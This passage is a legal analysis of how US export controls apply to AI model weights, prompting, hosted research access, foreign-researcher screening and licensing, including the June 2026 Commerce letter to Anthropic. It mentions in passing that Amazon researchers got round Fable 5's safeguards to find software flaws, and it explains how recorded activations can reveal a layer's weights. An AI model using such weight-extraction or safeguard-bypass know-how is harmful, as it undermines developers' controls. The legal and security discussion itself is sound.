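Commerce could defend its position by pointing to distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, do this with its models. Commerce could argue that if enough prompting gives a competitor much of what it would get from the weights, then allowing the prompting amounts to releasing the technology.

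The risk of distillation is a good reason to worry about access, but treating a model's answers as a "release" of its weights misreads the word. A company that distils a model gets new weights that behave somewhat like the originals, but the answers have not revealed the original weights. That reading also covers far too many people, including a historian who sends an archived model fifty questions, even though distillation takes a great many more.

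The Harvard Law Review essay compares model access with object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reverse-engineer object code into something like the source code, though the process is slow and inefficient. BIS nevertheless excludes object code from the deemed-export rule. The essay argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering does not make access to object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model one.

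This argument is persuasive for a foreign user in Boston but doesn't help one in Paris, because the exclusion covers only deemed exports and sending object code to France is an ordinary export. For users abroad, a developer has to rely on the 2014 opinion and the simpler argument that no copy of the model leaves the United States. Commerce could also reply that BIS wrote an express exclusion for object code and has never written one for hosted models. That reply is weak because people who prompt a model receive only its answers, which is less than the program that recipients of object code get.

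BIS's earlier conduct also counts against the distillation argument. The diffusion rule's method of counting operations included a provision against distillation, so BIS knew about the problem in January 2025, yet it did not restrict customers' remote use of models.

### Can a single answer be controlled technology?

Rozenshtein raises the narrower possibility that some of a model's answers qualify as technology, if technology is information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein's example is an answer that helps someone carry out cyberattacks, since the EAR cover some equipment and software for that purpose. Release would not be in doubt on this theory, because the user receives the answer.

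Some of a model's answers do seem to be exports. Suppose a company's model sends a user in another country an unpublished method for making a controlled laser. If an engineer at the company had emailed the same text, it would have been an export of technology, and the fact that a model wrote it does not seem to change that. It is less clear who the exporter would be. The 2009 opinion might suggest that it is the user, but BIS was considering customers who created the data themselves and only rented the computing power.

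Few answers will qualify as controlled technology, however. The exclusion for published information covers much of what a chatbot repeats from its training data. The control list also usually covers only technology that is "required" for a listed item, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for the performance or function that BIS controls. General advice about lasers would not meet that test. Mayer Brown notes that the June letter did not identify any item for which Anthropic's models were necessary or required.

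The theory also supports a control on particular answers much better than a ban on the whole model. Rozenshtein recognises this, calling it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. He suggests that Commerce would have to justify a blanket ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters did not work. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that answers nobody has yet requested are only potential access, which BIS has said is not a release. That is a good objection to a blanket ban, but it would not help a developer whose model had already sent somebody a controlled answer.

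Rozenshtein's argument matters more for safety evaluators than for most users, because an evaluator testing whether a model can help with weapons or break into networks is deliberately looking for answers that might be controlled. A scholar who reruns a study of medical questions is unlikely to receive any. The developer could reduce the risk by grading the model's answers to an evaluator's tests on its own servers and giving a foreign evaluator only the scores.

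The case that ordinary prompting is not an export is considerably stronger than the case that it is. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* identifies the underlying difficulty: Commerce took rules written for separate transfers of an identifiable item and applied them to a service that is always available. But Commerce has acted on the opposite view, and a developer that receives a letter cannot safely rely on a 2014 opinion about other software to justify ignoring it.

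Letting someone prompt a model can break other rules even when it isn't an export. The EAR restrict how Americans may support foreign military-intelligence services and weapons of mass destruction, and providing a service can count as support. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia also cover certain cloud services. A developer therefore needs to know who its users are either way.

### Experiments on hosted weights

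The law is less clear for interpretability researchers, who want to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. BIS does not seem to have said whether activations or gradients count as technology. Its three advisory opinions are about people who rent computers or use software in the ordinary way, and none deals with a customer who studies how a hosted program works inside.

The easiest arrangement to defend is one in which the researcher submits an experiment and the developer's servers run it and return only the results. If the result is a score or a graph, this is quite close to the 2014 opinion. Fine-tuning does not obviously change the position, because the experiment alters the weights but the researcher does not receive them. If the researcher then downloads the altered weights to a computer in London, the developer has exported a model.

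The researcher's permissions matter more here than the server's location. A researcher who can run any code on the weights can usually display them. Until the weights are displayed, the researcher arguably has only potential access, but displaying them to a foreign person in California would be a release, and sending them to London would be an export. The developer can avoid most of the problem by blocking commands that display or copy the weights.

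Activations are harder to classify. They are arguably not technology, because a record of how a model processed one sentence does not enable anyone to build or run the model. But Charnock and colleagues warn that a large set of activations can reveal weights, and simple algebra shows how.

Many steps in a network multiply a list of input numbers, x, by a table of weights, W, to produce a list of output numbers, y:

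y = Wx

If x and y each contain 10,000 numbers, W contains 100 million weights. When the researcher records both x and y for one token, each of the 10,000 outputs gives one equation about the weights. After 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long essay, the researcher has 100 million equations for 100 million unknowns and can solve for every weight in W if the inputs are varied enough. In practice, rounding makes the solution less exact, and a researcher who sees only x or only y usually cannot solve for the weights. Gradients, which measure how changes in the network's inputs would affect its result, can reveal weights in much the same way because computing them involves multiplying by the same tables.

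The comparison with object code is therefore much less reassuring for activations than for prompts. Distillation produces a different model, and reverse engineering a program takes skill and patience, but solving these equations is routine and yields the original weights. A researcher who receives full recordings from both sides of a layer has arguably received the layer, while one who receives only averages, or recordings from a few selected points, almost certainly has not. Most activation studies would fall somewhere in between, and nobody can say exactly where a release begins until BIS gives guidance.

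The documents that come with the experiment may pose a bigger export-control problem than the measurements. A researcher can hardly interpret activations without knowing something about the model's architecture, and perhaps how the developer trained it. If that information is unpublished, explaining it to a foreign colleague in California is a fairly clear release of technology, and emailing it to London is an export. The developer has to classify this information separately from the weights.

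If courts accepted the reading in Commerce's June 2026 letter, hosted experiments would almost certainly count as exports, because they give a researcher more access than a customer gets. Mayer Brown notes that a broad reading of the letter could also require licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems.

### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would settle part of this dispute by giving BIS express power to regulate remote access to anything subject to the EAR. In the definition Latham & Watkins quotes, remote access means access by a foreign person, through a network, from somewhere other than the item's physical location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

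A model on a server in Virginia is subject to the EAR, so a French citizen who prompted it from Paris would fit this definition if the Secretary made that finding. A French citizen who prompted it from Boston apparently would too. A foreign researcher who ran experiments on the weights would also fit, whether or not the results revealed anything about the weights. The government could have trouble making the finding for an old model, since it would have to explain why using a model weaker than several free ones posed a serious risk.

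If the bill became law, it would change nothing until BIS wrote regulations specifying which items and users needed a licence. The bill's sponsors have talked mainly about Chinese companies renting advanced American chips, and the Senate version mentions training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or abusive surveillance. Those examples do not obviously include studying a finished model, although fine-tuning one is a form of training.

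The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. The House passed the current version on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), a bill-tracking page, lists the Senate version's latest action as its referral to the Banking Committee on 17 December 2025. If the bill has not passed, on its own or as part of a larger one, by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

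Opponents of the June letter cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today. Senator Dave McCormick, one of the bill's sponsors, said that BIS lacks it for remote use of chips, and Mayer Brown thinks the bill reflects legislators' judgement that BIS needs more authority. The bill is useful but not very strong evidence, because legislators sometimes introduce bills to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have, and courts are wary of using an unpassed bill to interpret an older law.

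The wording of the existing law probably matters more. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its authority, lists what an export "includes", which leaves more room for additions than BIS's own regulation, which sets out what an export "means". BIS could therefore try to amend the regulation to cover remote use without waiting for Congress. That would be easier to defend than stretching the word "release" in a letter to one company. The amendment might still fail, because the statute's two examples are an item leaving the country and somebody handing over technology or source code.

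BIS was more cautious about rented computing power in November 2026. It required licences for the chips rather than for remote use, which suggests that it still has some doubt about its power to control remote use directly.

### The five acts and the three researchers

The table below shows the position of the two researchers abroad for the archived model. The second row assumes that they travel to the United States.

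| What the developer allows | French citizen in Paris | Indian citizen at the British institute | How clear the law is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a copy | Export to France | Export to the United Kingdom, with a possible deemed reexport to India | Settled |
| Reading the weight files in the United States | Deemed export to France | Deemed export, normally to India | Fairly clear, if weights are technology |
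| Running hosted experiments that return only results | Probably not an export | Probably not an export | Unsettled |
| Receiving activations or gradients | Depends on how much they reveal | Depends on how much they reveal | Unsettled |
| Sending prompts | Probably not an export | Probably not an export | Disputed since June 2026 |

An export does not necessarily need a licence. If the archived model is EAR99 and the checks on the people and their plans find no problems, the developer could currently allow all five without one. If BIS later restricts the model, the lower rows would give the developer a reasonable argument for continuing some of the work, though it would be wise to ask BIS first.

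The Chinese citizen in Boston is a US permanent resident, so none of the activities in the table are deemed exports when this researcher does them in the United States. Taking a copy of the file to a conference in Toronto would still be an export to Canada.

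## Checking the researcher's nationality and obtaining permission

When giving a person access to controlled technology counts as an export, the developer has to work out which country it is exporting to. BIS has its own way of assigning a country to a person, and that country can differ from the one on the person's passport.

### Who counts as a foreign person

US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders) and protected people, mainly refugees and those with asylum, are not foreign persons under BIS's definition. Everyone else is, however long they have lived in the country. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* lists tourists, students, scholars, diplomats and airline staff among foreign persons. A scientist who has spent eight years in Boston on work visas and has applied for a green card is still a foreign person until the government grants it.

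The Boston researcher has a green card, so Chinese citizenship makes no difference here, even for technology that BIS would never license to China.

The researcher's employer can matter. BIS counts an organisation as a foreign person if it is neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there. Foreign government agencies also count, including their diplomatic missions in the United States. If the Boston researcher wanted the weights on behalf of a Chinese consulate, the developer would in effect be releasing them to the consulate.

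BIS gives a stricter example in its FAQs. An Indian scientist on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List wants to join an American company's training programme, where the company will discuss technology that normally needs no licence for India. BIS says the company needs a licence anyway, because the scientist still works for the listed organisation and BIS treats sharing technology with the scientist as sharing it with the employer. If the scientist had left the organisation, the company would need a licence only for technology that requires one for India.

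For an EAR99 model, this is probably the most likely way for a developer to need a licence without sending anything abroad. The developer would need one for a visiting scholar on leave from a listed Chinese university, but not for a former professor who had resigned from it. BIS's example concerns a foreign national, so it is less clear whether a green-card holder on leave from a listed university would also require a licence. The same reasoning seems to apply, so the developer should ask the Boston researcher about current employers as well as immigration status.

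### Which country a foreign person belongs to

A foreign person may have several citizenships, or live permanently in a country without being a citizen of it. BIS generally counts whichever citizenship or permanent residence the person obtained last. Its FAQs give the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident or citizen of the United Kingdom. BIS treats a release of technology to this person as a transfer to the United Kingdom, whether the release happens in London, on a visit to Germany or in the United States.

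So the developer needs to know the London researcher's British immigration status, as well as their Indian nationality, to determine which country's rules apply. If the researcher is in Britain on an ordinary work visa, the rules for India apply. If the researcher has indefinite leave to remain, the usual British form of permanent residence, the rules for the United Kingdom apply instead.

The French researcher presumably counts as French, but the developer should still ask whether the researcher has since become a citizen or permanent resident of another country. A French citizen who had recently become a permanent resident of China would normally count as Chinese under this policy, even while living in Paris. When someone's status is uncertain, BIS will look at their family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country to treat as theirs.

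The arms regulations, which the State Department administers, are much stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that under them, a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residence. Someone born in China who is now only a French citizen would count as French under the EAR and as both French and Chinese under the arms regulations. A company that uses one questionnaire for both sets of rules may therefore ask people about old nationalities that are irrelevant to an AI model.

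### Colleagues inside a foreign institute

Suppose the developer has sent listed weights to the British institute with any required permission. If the institute then shows them to an employee who counts as Indian, it makes a deemed reexport to India. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Re-Exports*, a guide for researchers, warns that this can happen when an overseas partner adds people to a project or makes technology available through remote access.

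The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts many of these releases. The simplest exemption applies when the institute is allowed to have the technology and the United States would allow its export to the employee's country without a licence or under a licence exception. If the archived model is EAR99, it can normally go to India without a licence, so the institute can share it with the Indian researcher today, even if the fellowship is short.

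If BIS listed the weights again, the institute could still use an exemption for nationals of close partner countries, which BIS puts in Country Group A:5. The group includes Britain and France, and BIS added India as its 37th member in August 2018, according to the Federal Register (2018). The Indian researcher would have to be a permanent and regular employee of the institute and not on a US blacklist, and the release would have to take place in the United States or one of the partner countries. The diffusion rule, however, put India in the second tier, so the developer has to check which list of favoured countries applies.

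This exemption has a stricter nationality test than usual. The employee must be a national only of countries in the group, so someone with French and Lebanese citizenship would not qualify, even if the French citizenship came later.

The table assumes that BIS has listed the weights again, that sending them to India requires a licence and that the institute has permission to hold them.

| The Indian researcher's position in London | Country BIS counts | Does the institute need a further licence? |
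|---|---|---|
| Work visa, permanent job at the institute | India | No, if the researcher has no nationality outside the partner group |
| Work visa, six-month fellowship | India | Yes |
| Permanent residence in Britain | United Kingdom | No |
| British citizenship, obtained last | United Kingdom | No |

BIS requires more for employees from other countries, such as a Chinese citizen at the same institute. The person must still be a permanent employee, and the institute must have procedures to prevent diversion. The institute must also meet one of several other conditions. A security clearance from the British government is enough, as is compliance with an agreement between Britain and the United States about a similar provision in the arms regulations.

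Otherwise the institute can screen the employee itself. It must get a non-disclosure agreement, check for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, and keep records for at least five years. BIS states that nationality alone does not prohibit access, but it presumes that an employee with such contacts poses a risk. It defines substantive contacts to include regular travel to the country and continuing contact with its nationals. A Chinese citizen who calls relatives every week and flies home every summer could easily meet that definition, so many of the employees who need this route would probably not pass the screening.

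These exemptions cover releases by the institute, not by the developer. If the Indian researcher flew to California and the developer's staff opened the weight files for them, that would be a deemed export, and the exemption for partner countries would not apply. A researcher could therefore find it easier to study a copy of listed weights already in London than to study them at the developer's offices.

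### Research intended for publication

The fundamental-research exclusion is broad, but it does not exempt all academic work from export controls. It is the main reason university researchers sometimes assume that the controls do not apply to them. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, technology and software that arise from fundamental research and are intended for publication are not subject to the EAR. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

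The exclusion covers the results of research but not the controlled inputs. If the French researcher studies how the archived model represents grammar, the EAR doesn't cover the eventual paper, but it does cover the weights and any unpublished description of the architecture. A fine-tuned copy is harder to classify, because the research produced it but it contains most of what was in the original, so the developer should treat it like the original.

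The weights themselves might not be controlled if their developer shares them with researchers before a planned public release. BIS treats some material as published when its owner submits it to researchers doing fundamental research and intends it to become public if accepted for publication. A developer preparing to release a model openly could try to rely on this rule when sending the weights to a few foreign laboratories first. The rule would not cover the archived model, because its developer has no plan to publish it.

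Researchers can also lose the exclusion by signing a contract that gives the developer too much control over publication. A developer that shares a closed model will usually want to see the paper first. BIS accepts such a review if its only purpose is to protect patents and it causes no more than a temporary delay, or if the sponsor only checks that the paper does not accidentally reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied. If the contract also lets the developer block a paper because the results are embarrassing, the researchers are no longer free to publish, and their results may become subject to the EAR.

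Safety testers who find a way around a model's safeguards often agree to keep it secret until the developer has fixed the problem. The finding is probably subject to the EAR during this embargo, because the embargo is neither a patent delay nor a check for the developer's secrets. Once the embargo ends, the exclusion applies again. Being subject to the EAR makes little difference for most findings, because they would be EAR99 anyway. It could matter if the tester had found something on the control list, such as a technique for building certain hacking tools.

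### The Roth prosecution

John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, went to prison after sharing controlled research with his graduate students. In the mid-2000s he worked on a US Air Force project to develop plasma devices that could help control drones in flight. A small company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, held the contract, and Roth's laboratory did part of the research. Two of his students were foreign, one from China and one from Iran.

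Roth and the company planned to give the controlled data to an American student and to keep the Chinese student on work that was not controlled. The separation broke down as the students shared results. The university's export-control officer warned Roth that export controls covered the project, but Roth still took project material on a trip to China.

A jury convicted Roth in 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison. The appeals court upheld the convictions in 2011. It held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the government's list of military items.

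The charges arose under the arms regulations, and the project was military from the start. A scholar who reruns old medical questions on an EAR99 model is in a very different position. But a laboratory with a copy of listed weights could make the same practical mistake by letting a foreign student work on the results and relying on colleagues to keep the weights separate. People who share an office tend to share files, so it would be safer to put the weights on a machine that the student cannot log in to.

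### Findings that a company keeps secret

Cryptographers normally publish their work. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), however, the two AI companies said they had restricted access to weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics used to keep data secret and verify identities online. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked them to pause such research and limit further work to a small team. The companies did not announce a pause.

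Under BIS's rules, a company can bring research results under the EAR by deciding to keep them restricted, even if they came from fundamental research. A foreign cryptographer who asks to check these findings is therefore asking for unpublished technology. Some of it might also be on the control list, which has entries for encryption and tools that break it. Similar results published by other people would not help the cryptographer.

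An outside researcher who found such a weakness independently, and had agreed to no restrictions, would have more freedom because the company's decision would not bind them. The researcher could also voluntarily submit the paper to the US government for review. BIS still considers such work intended for publication if the researcher releases it in line with the review and any resulting controls.

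### Applying for a licence

If the developer needs a licence to release technology to a foreign person in the United States, it applies to BIS. The *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) allow only one foreign person per application. If an application names more than one, BIS returns it without considering it, so a visiting team of six auditors would need six applications.

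The developer has to submit:

- copies of the person's passport, visa and work authorisation
- a letter that explains who the person is, where the release will happen, what technology it involves and what the person will do with it
- a résumé covering education, jobs, research and military service, with an explanation for any gaps
- a technology control plan showing how the developer will keep the technology from people without permission

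BIS asks for a detailed account of the work and warns that "for research purposes" is not enough. An interpretability researcher would need to say which parts of the model the study involves, what measurements they would take and what they would keep. The developer must also give a dollar value, but BIS accepts a nominal $1.

The control plan is the part a developer can do most to improve. In its FAQs, BIS says it looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. For an archived model, the plan could require a locked room, a computer with no internet connection and a log of every file the visitor opens.

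These guidelines fit an ordinary job better than a short audit. BIS asks for the technology's entry on the control list, but a model that needed a licence only because of an is-informed letter would have no specific entry. The usual conditions are also designed for employees. The developer must report once a year on changes in the foreign person's job or immigration status, and the person must certify in writing that they understand the licence and will not pass on the technology without any required permission. BIS recognises that annual reports may not make sense for visits of less than a year.

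BIS's policy is to approve an application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the developer accepts the conditions. The agency also considers the licensing policy for the technology. Approval is therefore plausible for a French or Indian researcher with a clear project, but much harder to get for someone connected to an organisation on the Entity List. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, the agency granted only 16 new licences for companies on that list in the last three quarters of 2025.

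Some deemed exports of a technology can be exempt from licensing even when the technology is on the control list. Since October 2022, US companies have been able to release certain controlled technology for advanced computing and chipmaking to Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence, according to *BIS can better minimize risk of unauthorized releases to China, report says*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The diffusion rule contained a narrower waiver for some companies' permanent staff. If BIS controlled model weights again, it could also waive licences for research visitors.

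### How long a decision takes

BIS issues the licence, but the Defense, Energy and State Departments also review applications, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the timetable. BIS has nine days to examine an application before it may pass it to the other departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials and, if necessary, to a more senior one. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the president within 90 days, although the count pauses in a few circumstances, such as while BIS waits for the applicant to answer a question.

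If BIS plans to refuse permission, it sends the applicant a letter explaining why. The refusal takes effect 45 days later unless the applicant persuades BIS to change its decision.

In 2025, BIS processed about 30,500 applications in an average of 62 days. These figures cover every kind of export, including machinery, so they give only a rough idea of how long a foreign researcher would wait. In fiscal 2023, the agency processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. That was close to its normal volume. The Commerce Department OIG (2024), the department's internal watchdog, counted 189,814 decisions over the five fiscal years to 2022, or about 38,000 a year.

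Critics blame the agency's current leadership for the delays. A July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), says that the Commerce Department has lost about a fifth of its staff and that licensing has slowed drastically. BIS replies in its annual report that the average processing time is well under the 90-day limit, that it was already 60 days in 2024, and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in 2025. The timing supports BIS, because most of the rise came before the current administration took office.

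But the average is a poor guide to the worst cases because it excludes applications that BIS has not finished processing. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), a survey by an industry group, some companies reported applications pending for one to two years, while most respondents said that comparable licences used to take one to three months. These companies trade with China and have an interest in faster approvals, so their experience is probably worse than that of a developer applying for a French scholar.

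Two months is tolerable for a historian studying an archived model, but probably too long for an auditor testing a new model before release. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers sometimes get less than a week with a model, and such a test would end long before an average application was decided. A developer that expects to need foreign auditors for a controlled model should apply well before the model is ready to test.

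### Penalties

A developer can face a civil penalty for an unlicensed export even if it did not know it was breaking the law. The maximum is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For wilful violations, the criminal maximum is 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. If a developer gives an academic free access, the transaction may have little monetary value, so the fixed civil maximum would usually apply. Several unlicensed releases could still count as separate violations.

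BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. The biggest recent cases involved sales of chipmaking equipment and chip-design software to organisations on the Entity List. The chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million in a settlement announced in February 2026. The penalty for letting a university visitor see a file without the required permission would be much smaller, closer to the $200,000 that New Focus paid over its unlicensed exports.

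### A licence exception that protects security researchers

The US government has already had to write export controls that would not stop people from finding and fixing software flaws. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict products connected with intrusion software. BIS defines this roughly as software designed to evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and then take data or change how the computer runs. The aim was to stop companies from selling spying tools to repressive governments.

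BIS published its first proposal for carrying out the agreement in May 2015. It would have required licences for exports to almost every country except Canada, with very few exceptions, and the controls covered technology for developing intrusion software as well as finished products. Security researchers often need to exchange such technology. To prove a flaw is real, they may write code that exploits it and explain the method to the company whose product is at risk. Under the proposal, an American who sent such an explanation to a software company in Germany might have had to wait for a licence while the flaw remained open. A company with security staff of several nationalities might also have needed deemed-export licences for its own employees.

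BIS said it did not mean to restrict ordinary research on vulnerabilities, but the wording was too broad for researchers to rely on that assurance. After strong criticism from researchers and technology companies, BIS did not adopt the proposal. In 2017, the United States persuaded its Wassenaar partners to agree to changes that protected vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyberattacks. BIS issued a new rule in 2021 with a licence exception for cybersecurity items, section 740.22 of the EAR.

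The exception lets companies send many cybersecurity items abroad without a licence, but restricts exports to some governments and to private recipients in countries that raise security concerns. The final wording, printed alongside the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2024), lifts the restriction on private recipients for vulnerability disclosure, incident response and deemed exports. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item to attack a system without its owner's permission.

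This is a useful model for future controls on AI weights. BIS protected an activity, reporting flaws to people who can fix them, instead of deciding who is a genuine researcher. A similar exception for AI could allow foreign auditors to test a controlled model and report the results to its developer. It should also cover deemed exports, so an auditing firm would not need a separate licence for each foreign employee.

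The comparison with cybersecurity is weaker for full copies of the weights. A report describing a flaw loses much of its value to an attacker once the company fixes the flaw, but a copied model remains just as useful after the audit, and the developer cannot take it back. BIS could reasonably grant an exception for tests on the developer's servers and still require a licence to send the weights. The exception would also need to cover scholars who study how a model works without looking for specific flaws, since a rule copied too closely from cybersecurity could leave them out.

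### Screening without illegal discrimination

If a developer let only US citizens work with its weights because of concerns about export controls, it would exclude the Boston researcher for no reason in export law and could break employment law. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from refusing to hire US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents because of their citizenship status. According to BIS's FAQs, the EAR do not regulate hiring.

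In April 2023 the Justice Department issued guidance telling employers that export laws do not require or permit them to limit jobs to US citizens, because permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum may also receive controlled technology without a licence. An employer may ask about a worker's status to decide whether it needs an export licence. But it should keep those questions separate from the form on which every new employee proves their right to work, and must not demand particular documents for that form.

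General Motors agreed to pay a civil penalty of $365,000 that month. According to the Justice Department, the company had combined the two checks and required permanent residents to show a valid foreign passport, although they could prove their right to work with other documents. The requirement was an unnecessary obstacle because a permanent resident is not a foreign person under the EAR, whichever passport they hold.

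The two laws classify some people differently. A green-card holder who fails to apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible can lose protection against citizenship-status discrimination, but still counts as a US person for deemed exports. People on temporary work visas also lack that protection. Separate laws forbid discrimination based on national origin, so employers still cannot reject people for being of Chinese origin.

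Another exception covers discrimination that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires. A developer relying on it would need to point to the specific requirement, not just a general fear of export penalties.

For a job that involves controlled weights, the developer can ask every candidate whether they are a US citizen, a permanent resident, a refugee or a person with asylum. Only candidates who answer "no" must give their latest citizenship or permanent residence, and only those who need a licence must supply the résumé and passport copies that BIS requires. These checks are manageable for a handful of staff or visiting auditors, but much harder for a service with millions of users, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

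Employment law applies less clearly when an outside scholar asks to use a model. But if the developer hires an auditing firm and tells it to send only US citizens, the firm may break the law when it staffs the project. The developer should instead ask for people who are not foreign persons under the EAR, which would let the firm send the Boston researcher.

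## When the government restricts one model by letter

BIS sends an is-informed letter privately to one company, and the letter can take effect at once. A developer therefore can't look it up before replying to a researcher, the way it can look up the control list, the definitions and the nationality rules. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of these letters to require a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later, but the episode is still the best guide to what could happen to a foreign researcher in the middle of a study.

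### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model, but the company added strong safeguards to Fable 5 and offered it to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use AI to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems.

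The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and could use it to find software flaws. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a statement from that evening in which the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

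Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept running.

The order was strictly a licence requirement, though many reports described it as a ban on anyone without US citizenship. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the order used the EAR's ordinary definition of a foreign person, which excludes US permanent residents. Anthropic could in theory have applied for licences, but each foreign person needed a separate application and the wait was typically about two months, so licensing was unworkable for a public service.

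On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models.

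| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign employees |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with international partners still waiting |

Anthropic had been negotiating in the meantime. It trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but that also stops more harmless coding requests. It also promised to give the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power for tests, and warn promptly of serious weaknesses. None of these promises concerned foreign testers.

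### How is-informed letters normally work

BIS sometimes learns that a buyer is dangerous even though no entry on the control list covers the goods. It can send the seller a letter much faster than it can change a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, usually to stop sales to specific customers. The letters often come before a broader public rule. HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025.

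A letter of this kind imposes the new licence requirement only on the company that receives it. Competitors can keep selling similar products unless they get letters too. The government does not normally publish the letters, so a researcher who loses access may not be able to find out why. Anthropic's letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June.

Commerce's letter to Anthropic was unusual mainly for its breadth. It required a licence for every foreign person, rather than just for a suspicious customer or a few countries. BIS had by then promised not to enforce the only list entry for advanced model weights, so there was no general rule for the letter to build on.

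Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. BIS would publish the technical features that worry it, and every developer could then check its own models against them.

### The two powers Commerce cited

The first power, in the Export Control Reform Act at 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows Commerce to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The statute lists informing a person that they need a licence as an example of such a control, so the use of a letter was not the problem.

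Congress required the government to identify emerging technologies through an interagency process with public notice. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short a time for Commerce to have consulted the public about it. Commerce might cite its 2018 request for comments on a long list of possible emerging technologies, which included artificial intelligence, but asking for ideas about a whole field falls short of deciding that a particular technology is essential to national security.

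The second power is in the EAR themselves, at 15 CFR 744.22(b). It lets BIS require a licence for a named item when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about those services, but it found no precedent for using this provision to restrict every nationality.

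A restriction that extends beyond the listed countries has some justification, because goods often reach a hostile government through a buyer elsewhere. A Chinese agency could use an account opened by a company in Paris, but it could also use one opened in Ohio, which the order did not restrict. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, and Commerce never explained publicly why they would be more likely than their American colleagues to pass a model to Russian intelligence. A restriction should require more evidence of diversion the further it goes beyond the listed countries, and the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the letter did not even identify the military-intelligence uses in question.

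Both powers also depend on there being an export, which is doubtful when a user only sends prompts.

The Harvard Law Review essay considers whether the government could have used economic sanctions instead, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. It concludes that sanctions would have had an even weaker legal basis, because the main sanctions statute forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the EAR's exclusion for widely distributed software. That defence seems weak for a closed model, because Anthropic's customers received answers but were never free to copy or share the model.

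### The government's reasons

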